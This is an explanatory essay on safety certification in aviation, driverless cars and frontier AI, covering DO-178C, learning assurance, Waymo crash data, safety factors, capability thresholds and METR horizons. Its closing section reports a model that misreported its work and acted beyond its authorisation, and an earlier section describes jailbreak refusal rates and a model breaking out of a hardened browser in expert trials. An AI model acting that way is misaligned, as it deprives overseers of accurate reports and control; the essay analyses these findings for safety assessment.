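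The software standard DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe, turns these grades into five levels. They range from level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, such as a seat-back film menu. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D, and at level A someone other than the author must check 30 of them. No level assigns the software a failure rate, because a programming mistake is either there or not, whereas pumps and wires wear out at rates engineers can measure. Regulators instead ask for more care where a mistake would do more harm.

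Much of that care goes into requirements. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, from opening in flight. She writes a requirement for the system, then derives one for the software, which must keep the reversers locked unless the aircraft is on the ground. From that she derives requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, such as sending the unlock command only if the switches on both main wheels are closed. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code and to a test. This exposes unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also show what the software does with invalid inputs, degraded sensors and failed equipment.

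Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the reverser switches: both closed, only the left closed, and only the right closed.

### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

Now suppose that the software has to find a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write the detailed requirements, because they would have to define a runway in pixels, for wet and dry surfaces, low sun and worn paint. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by breaking requirements down. An engineer can then trace the network as a whole to the requirement "find the runway", but she can't say which requirement a particular weight serves,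 or whether some weights do something nobody asked for.

The coverage test is almost meaningless for a neural network. The network uses a short program that multiplies and adds, so processing a single photograph can run practically every line. The developer would then have nearly complete coverage but know almost nothing about how the network handles other photographs.

Updates are also harder to certify. A programmer who corrects one module of ordinary software can retest only that module and whatever depends on it. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so the old test results are no longer evidence that any part of the new network works.

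Part of the older method still applies. Once training ends and the developer freezes the weights, the network is fixed arithmetic, so the same image produces the same answer every time. Developers can put the program that does this arithmetic, and the computer it runs on, through the usual approval process. The only difficulty is whether the weights are the right ones. In 2021 a joint committee of SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation standards, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The report analyzes why existing standards could not be relied on for machine learning.

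### How much testing it would take

A developer might hope to avoid all this by testing the finished network enough to show that it is reliable. The testing time required depends on the failure rate she wants to rule out.

The 3/*n* rule for clean trials has a counterpart for hours of operation. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is

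e^(−*rT*)

A clean run is weak evidence if a bad system could easily have produced it. To have 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*r*

For a catastrophic aircraft failure, the maximum allowed rate *r* is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the required test time *T* is three billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate that many. Because testing would take this long for any software, whether learned or written by hand, aviation certifies the development process as well as the result.

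The target is easier to reach for cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, calculated the equivalent figure when American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But it drove those miles with many versions of its software, and adding them up assumes that no update made the car worse.

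It takes far less testing to show that a system is bad than to show that it is good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A regulator could reject such a system after a week of testing, so the 3/*r* problem arises only with systems that are already quite good.

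### Learning assurance for a runway detector

EASA replaces line-by-line tracing with learning assurance, a set of checks on how a developer turns data into a network. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA draws a W, adding a second set of requirements and tests for data and training. The runway detector example, whose numbers are invented, shows how the steps fit together.

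The developer first declares the operating domain she wants approved. For example, she might limit it to paved runways at least 800 metres long, in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres, seen on a normal approach from between 200 metres and 5 kilometres away. EASA also asks applicants what the system should not be used for, which in this case would include night landings and snow-covered runways.

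The domain determines what data she needs. If she divides five factors (distance, sun angle, surface, weather and approach angle) into four bands each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Counting her pictures for each combination will show that she has thousands of dry runways at noon and perhaps none of a wet runway with the sun just above it. EASA wants evidence on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data represents the real operation. Completeness and representativeness can conflict, since a collection that matches ordinary flying will contain very little of the rare weather in which the system is most likely to fail.

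She must also keep some data out of training to use as a test. She should set aside whole airports rather than a random tenth of the video frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the network would already have trained on almost the same pictures.

The next step, training, still involves a good deal of craft, because the developer can choose the network's shape and step size by trial and error. She has to record and justify her choices, record the data and software versions, and keep the whole configuration under control, so that someone else can repeat the run or find out what changed. Approval does not depend on a theory of why the network learned, though Rahimi would have liked better reasons for these choices than that they worked.

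She then tests generalisation by verifying the trained model on the airports it has never seen. She tests robustness separately, by adding glare, a dirty lens or vibration to the pictures. If the detector must pick out the wrong strip of ground on fewer than one approach in a thousand, then by the 3/*r* rule she needs about 3,000 approaches without such an error. Three thousand frames from ten approaches would not be enough, because frames from the same approach are not independent. EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find usable methods for measuring data completeness, generalisation and robustness, so the techniques for this are not settled.

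Engineers often round a trained network's weights to fit the aircraft's smaller computer, which changes the network slightly. They then have to verify it again on the aircraft's hardware. Once it is in service, the operator watches for incidents, declining performance and changes in the data, such as a new style of runway marking.

All this might support a claim of one error in a thousand approaches, but a catastrophic failure has to be about a million times rarer. The design around the network has to provide the rest of the reduction in risk. A conventional program could compare the camera's answer with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of runways, and withdraw the guidance if they disagree, so that the pilot lands by other means or climbs away. If the check misses one error in 10,000 and its misses are unrelated to the network's errors, a dangerous error gets through about once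 in ten million approaches. Leveson's warning about separately written programs applies here, because this calculation fails if one cause can mislead both the network and the check. A camera and a satellite receiver at least have few causes of error in common. Similarly, EASA may not require formal qualification of a software tool that organisations use on the ground if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

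### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's requirements are still proposals. The agency published its first notice on the subject, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice covers networks trained on fixed data, at EASA's level 1, where the AI assists a person, and level 2, where it may act under a person's oversight. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's account of its work in September 2026 lists only the first notice.

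In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of the last of its three planned concept papers on AI. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and level 3, where a system may operate with no person present. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August.

Companies also want an agreed method for meeting such rules, and the joint committee has been writing one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment on 1 August 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that month, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. Whether the committee met that date is unclear. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning are not due until mid-2027.

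The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that have finished learning from systems that keep learning in service. The agency is still working on guidance for approving them, and Military & Aerospace Electronics expects manufacturers to begin with narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA and Boeing were in the group that helped EASA write its notice. The FAA's involvement makes the two regulators less likely to adopt incompatible rules.

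### Approval on the road

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and those standards barely cover how a computer should drive. In 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation, published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting.

UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a list of manoeuvres that the car has to pass. It gives long lists of hazards and possible gaps that the argument should address, from dirty sensors to people who behave oddly near the road. The developer can set some items aside but has to explain why. An independent assessor reviews the case. The developer also chooses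 measurements that would show, once the car is in service, that a claim was wrong. If the developer claims that the car detects pedestrians at 60 metres and the logs show detections at 40, the claim has failed even if the car has hit nobody. The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the argument, so much depends on the assessor.

Waymo also relies on an argument that it updates as evidence comes in. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) places the company's crash results within what Waymo calls its safety determination lifecycle. Before a release, Waymo analyses hazards, tests on closed courses and replays dangerous situations in simulation. After the release, staff compare what happens on the road with their predictions and use the comparison to inform later releases.

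Waymo's crash record could not have justified its first driverless release. Waymo puts the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse at 0.21 per million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that its cars match that rate would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. In 2020 they drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Having no such crashes over that distance would rule out only rates above about 40 per million miles, nearly 200 times the benchmark. Miles with a safety driver help, but they are evidence about the car and the driver together. The early passengers were therefore relying on the safety case, because the crash statistics came later.

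### Waymo's crash record

The most recent comparison in a peer-reviewed journal appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and others at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, limited to vehicle types, road types and places that match Waymo's operations.

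Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury. Of the eleven crash types the study examined, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and airbag crashes 91 per cent lower (76 to 98). Injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians or a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. No crash type was significantly more frequent.

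The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group, has since done a similar comparison, though no journal has yet published it. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. It leaves out motorways for both.

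| Crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
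| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes. An interval that includes 1, such as the one for being hit from behind, means there may be no difference. The poor cyclist result rests on three crashes and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than half the human rate to three times higher. Waymo's own study, which had more miles and counted only injuries, is better evidence on cyclists.

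### Objections to the human baseline

Teoh and colleagues concede that beating the average driver does not make a car safe, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. The average is still the right baseline for predicting how a city's crashes would change if robotaxis replaced a cross-section of its driving. A sober passenger who usually drives carefully may want a stricter comparison. Waymo has made one by simulating how its software and a model of a sober, constantly attentive driver would handle the same conflicts. That evidence is weaker than crash counts because it depends on the company's own simulator.

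Some critics say Waymo has driven on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Leaving out motorways corrects for only part of this difference, and Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for the rest because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which uses 127 million miles, finds that human crash rates on city streets are highest at night and at weekends, with a peak between midnight and 4 a.m. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, an all-day average makes the human benchmark too low.

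The mix of cities has little effect on the overall comparison. Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the police-reported human crash rate is only 2.40 per million miles. Weighting the IIHS's human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.8, and Waymo's reduction from 68 per cent to about 67. However, the results differ widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on just two crashes.

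About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the IIHS studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures this effect in federal crash reports from all the driverless operators. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison of injuries alone, but it does not explain why there were 68 per cent fewer crashes of all severities. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to hazards may be a real benefit, unless the empty cars add to the traffic.

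The hardest problem is deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while more than half of crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. The IIHS researchers read each company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept 159 of 736 crashes across all operators. They call this judgement subjective, and it relies on the companies' own accounts. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of accounts, and it labelled 18 per cent of the crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting because the companies had not mentioned the airbag in the text. The IIHS avoided this error by treating every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

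Even so, the judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, and they would have had to count about 200 for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. Insurance claims, which usually come from people who were hurt or whose property was damaged, also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

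These results cover only Waymo. It is the only major robotaxi operator in the United States that publishes its driverless mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the others. At Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, 35 per cent of incidents were serious enough to report, compared with 18 per cent at Waymo. A good average can also hide a particular defect. In 2026 federal investigators began investigating after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

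### Whether statistics can support safety claims

Mary Shaw, who described how crafts become engineering disciplines, thinks statistical evidence has a more basic limit. Her July 2026 keynote, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), argues that language models rest on a statistical foundation that "cannot support the hard assurances" safety engineering needs. Engineers check at each step of the V that a part meets its specification, and suppliers rely on those specifications to build the next part. Shaw cites Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V because it provides probabilities when the next engineer needs a firm statement.

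Shaw does not think that ordinary software meets this ideal either. She retells Leveson's example of a chemical reactor whose computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean the valve setting, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Tracing would probably not have caught this error, because the code met the written requirement.

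Shaw proposes replacing the single verdict of "correct" with what she calls credentials. Each entry gives a property, its value, where the value came from, and how far to trust it. For the runway detector, one entry might record the required error rate of one in 1,000 approaches. Another might record no errors in 3,000 test approaches, with medium confidence because the tests covered only 40 airports. A third might record an experienced pilot's doubts about wet runways at dawn. The designer then decides how much confidence each property needs and looks for the cheapest combination of methods that provides it. Shaw admits that software engineers have no good catalogue of what each method can establish.

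Her argument is strong for aircraft, where the required failure rate is far below anything testing can demonstrate and nobody can supply the missing logical argument for a learned component. The runway design avoids this problem by leaving the hard assurance to the conventional check. Her argument seems too strong for cars. Nobody can prove that Waymo's software will brake for the next pedestrian, but a record of tens of millions of miles supports a useful claim about how often it crashes on the roads and in the cities where the cars drove. The cars had to be allowed on those roads before that record existed.

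### Domain, failure and fallback

Both fields manage without understanding the network because they limit what it has to do. Waymo's cars stayed off motorways throughout the IIHS study, and the runway detector only has to detect runways. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. The same model may help with a tax return, a chest pain and a computer program, so its developer cannot list the combinations of conditions it will face, let alone collect test cases for each. EASA's first notice excludes generative AI, which the agency plans to address later, according to Unmanned Airspace.

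The 3/*r* rule also works only if someone can recognise and count failures. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, and an engineer can measure how far the runway position reported by the detector is from the real one. If a chatbot gives a patient plausible but wrong advice, nobody may ever connect the advice with the harm. A developer can still test for a few narrowly defined failures, but a count of apparently failure-free conversations means little when nobody knows how many contained unnoticed failures.

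When the runway detector's confidence drops, the pilot can climb away. A robotaxi can stop, or ask a remote worker for advice. These fallbacks need testing too. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Declining to answer is a reasonable fallback for a chatbot if it detects the dangerous request. An AI agent that has already sent the email or deleted the files may have no safe fallback.

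A company can supply much of what is missing by building a narrow product around a general model. For example, a hospital might use a model only to suggest billing codes from a fixed list, with a clerk checking them. The hospital could sample the codes, count the errors and return to manual coding if there were too many. The results would support only that use, just as a steamboat's certificate covered only the waters it named.

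## Safety margins in the limits that AI developers set

A hospital can use a model only to suggest billing codes, but the company that trained the model can't keep every user's application that narrow. Instead, it limits how dangerous the model's abilities may become before stronger safeguards are in place. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published such limits. These limits provide a safety margin only if someone knows roughly how far they are from the danger.

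### Capacity divided by load

Engineers express a margin as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = capacity / expected load

The capacity is the load at which the part fails. The expected load is the largest one the designer thinks it will meet in use. Codes and common practice give typical minimum values:

| Part | Factor of safety |
|---|---|
| Structure of an airliner | 1.5 |
| Steel beam in an American building, against permanent bending | 1.67 |
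| Soil under a building's foundations | about 3 |
| Ropes of a European passenger lift with three or more ropes | 12 |

Lift ropes need a high safety factor partly because they wear as they bend over the pulleys. Soil needs a higher factor than steel mostly because designers know less about it. A steelworks makes beams to a specification and tests samples, whereas a designer may know the soil only from a few boreholes. American airliner rules apply the same reasoning to cast metal parts, which can have hidden cavities. For a less critical casting, the designer must multiply the usual safety factor of 1.5 by a further 2 if inspectors have only looked at it, but a further 1.25 is enough if they have also checked it for surface cracks and X-rayed it.

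A safety factor needs to be larger when strength and load are known less precisely. Suppose a beam can bear 150 units on average and meets an average load of 100, a factor of 1.5. Both figures are normally distributed and independent, with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between them then averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The beam fails when the gap falls below zero, 3.5 standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 5,000 cases. If poorer knowledge raises both standard deviations to 25, the same beam fails in about 8 per cent of cases. To bring the failure rate back to one in 5,000, the designer has to raise the average capacity to 225, a factor of 2.25.

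Airliners can use a safety factor of only 1.5, which saves weight, because their makers measure how much load the structure can bear. It has to hold 1.5 times the largest expected load for at least three seconds. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154 per cent of the largest expected load. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 150 per cent, and Airbus had to strengthen the design.

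### Load and capacity in a frontier model

For a frontier model, the load is probably best defined as its dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers. The capacity is then the highest level of dangerous ability that the developer's safeguards can contain. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. There is a margin if the developer notices the model approaching the threshold and has the stronger safeguards working before the model reaches it.

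Safety margins are hard to set for AI mainly because dangerous ability has no unit. The first safety frameworks instead used a measure from training called effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold. It wanted the tests to give warning while reaching the dangerous level would still take about six times as much effective compute. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning line at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the dangerous level. The safety factor for aircraft is also 1.5, but this is a coincidence.

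Under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions paired the framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, with early warning tests and an "alert threshold", a score chosen to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The company reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one cyber level without reaching the level itself. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Of the three companies' methods, this is the closest to an engineering margin because it sets a warning threshold separate from the limit.

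But the distance between those lines is meaningful only if dangerous ability grows fairly steadily with computing power. Lourie and colleagues found smooth trends on just 39 per cent of the tasks they examined, all of them ordinary benchmarks. A new tool or better later training can also raise a model's ability with little extra computing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. At "Critical", a model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. For models that the EU AI Act covers, OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the law's computing thresholds.

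### Acting before the evidence is in

A developer that is unsure how close a model is to a threshold can treat the threshold as already reached. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards against weapons misuse even though it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

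OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but switched on the safeguards for that level because it could not rule it out. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, posted that this was the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). His claim goes further than the system card, which supports only the statement that OpenAI's tests could no longer show the model to be below the High threshold.

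Astra, the next large step, began in the same way. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help.
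- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

This time OpenAI collected the evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI then named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later began releasing it with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

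In both cases OpenAI applied precautions before it had proof, as an engineer should when capacity or load is poorly known. But it had little warning before its August announcement. The results came from tests run "over the past few days", and OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before it published. It then paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, so some of that work had gone on without the protection the company now thought necessary. Because the safeguards for this threshold are supposed to cover development, a warning is most useful while the model is still clearly below it.

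OpenAI did measure some of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 per cent. OpenAI also uses classifiers (programs that look for misuse) and monitors suspicious accounts more closely, so refusal is only one layer of the capacity. The company believes that all the layers together sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It does not express this as a ratio, and it would be hard to say which quantities the ratio should compare.

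OpenAI is also changing the thresholds themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were near the critical levels, most of which date from 2023. Engineers revise their codes too, and a threshold set before anyone had seen models like these may well be in the wrong place. But if a company raises a limit as its product approaches that limit, outsiders need to see the new measurements that justify the change.

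### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to work like the overload sensor that stops a lift. It matched levels of ability with required safeguards, and the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped the pledge.

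According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now thinks that some commitments make sense only if its competitors make them too. If it stopped alone, it might fall behind less careful developers, which it thinks would be worse for safety. It has therefore turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, such as RAND's Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. One executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

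Anthropic now relies mainly on disclosure instead of the automatic stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 2 April, provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. An appendix explains how Anthropic's actions will depend on its competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some of them have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much.

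The competition argument is serious, because a steamboat owner who alone kept his boiler at 110 psi might have lost passengers to faster boats, where they would have been no safer. That is a reason to bind every owner, as Congress did in 1852. It doesn't show that a higher pressure is safe, because competition doesn't change the strength of a boiler. A commitment that lapses when rivals come close is least likely to hold in a race, when developers will be most tempted to cut corners. Whether the public is better off with Anthropic still in the race depends on whether a careful leader makes the others more careful, and nobody has good evidence on that.

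OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company still paused some training in 2026, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so a company can sometimes pause training on its own, at least for a few weeks.

### From 16 hours to four minutes

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has probably the best-known general scale of ability for AI agents, the 50 per cent time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks, more than a hundred of them, to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted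 chance is one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, because the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. We can write it in terms of odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* a number that says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at no less than 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about 3 hours.

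An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

(16/3)^*k* = 4, and *k* = ln 4 / ln 5.33 ≈ 0.828

A 99 per cent chance means odds of 99 to 1, so

(*h*/*t*)^0.828 = 99, and *h*/*t* = 99^(1/0.828) ≈ 257

Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, and 960/257 is a little under 4 minutes.

Someone who needed the model to succeed 99 times in 100 would therefore limit it to tasks that take a person about four minutes, if the curve held that far, which it may not. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If one task in a hundred were broken and impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 99 per cent.

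The four-minute estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours instead of 3, *k* becomes 1 and the 99 per cent horizon rises to almost 10 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is only a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours and the 80 per cent horizon was still 3, the curve would be flatter and the 99 per cent horizon would fall to about 45 seconds. Four minutes is therefore not a lower bound on the 99 per cent horizon. The estimate mainly shows how far a headline figure at 50 per cent can be from one that an engineer could use.

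Low success rates matter for misuse, because an attacker may need only one success. On the same curve, the model has a 10 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. Twenty-two independent attempts at 10 per cent each would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, but real attempts are not independent. METR found that, on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help mostly with that last group. Even so, a developer who wants a margin against misuse should care about tasks the model can only just do, rather than the ones it almost never fails, which are what matter to a customer who wants reliability.

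### When the gauge reaches its limit

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The strongest models now succeed on too many of its tasks, so METR has to extend the curve past the data, and a model at 20 hours may look much like one at 60. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same problem, which is one reason the newer flaws and the expert trials were useful.

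A developer that wanted to keep its models at half the dangerous level would need to measure their current level. Above 16 hours, METR's scale can show only that a model is at least that capable, so the developer couldn't tell how much margin remained. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts for days or weeks to time each one, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

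OpenAI proposed a different gauge in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it suggests that developers agree on successive capability thresholds, based mainly on perplexity and used alongside other tests. Perplexity is the loss *L* in another form:

perplexity = e^*L*

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls this measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

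Perplexity is useful as a measure of load because developers can predict loss quite accurately before a training run, and so could know in advance that a planned model would exceed a limit. It can also still distinguish between models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly. But two laboratories can compare perplexities only if they use the same text and count tokens in the same way, and rare dangerous behaviour hardly affects perplexity. Limits on perplexity could slow the growth of general ability, but developers would still have to test for particular dangers.

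### An acceptance test that stopped a release

Boiler inspectors and aircraft makers test the finished product and reject it if it fails. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal tests.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop halfway. It was also less reliable in telling users what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking permission or turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within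 its authorisation and on how it reported its work. Jain described a trade-off, since an agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful but also more likely to override deliberate restrictions.

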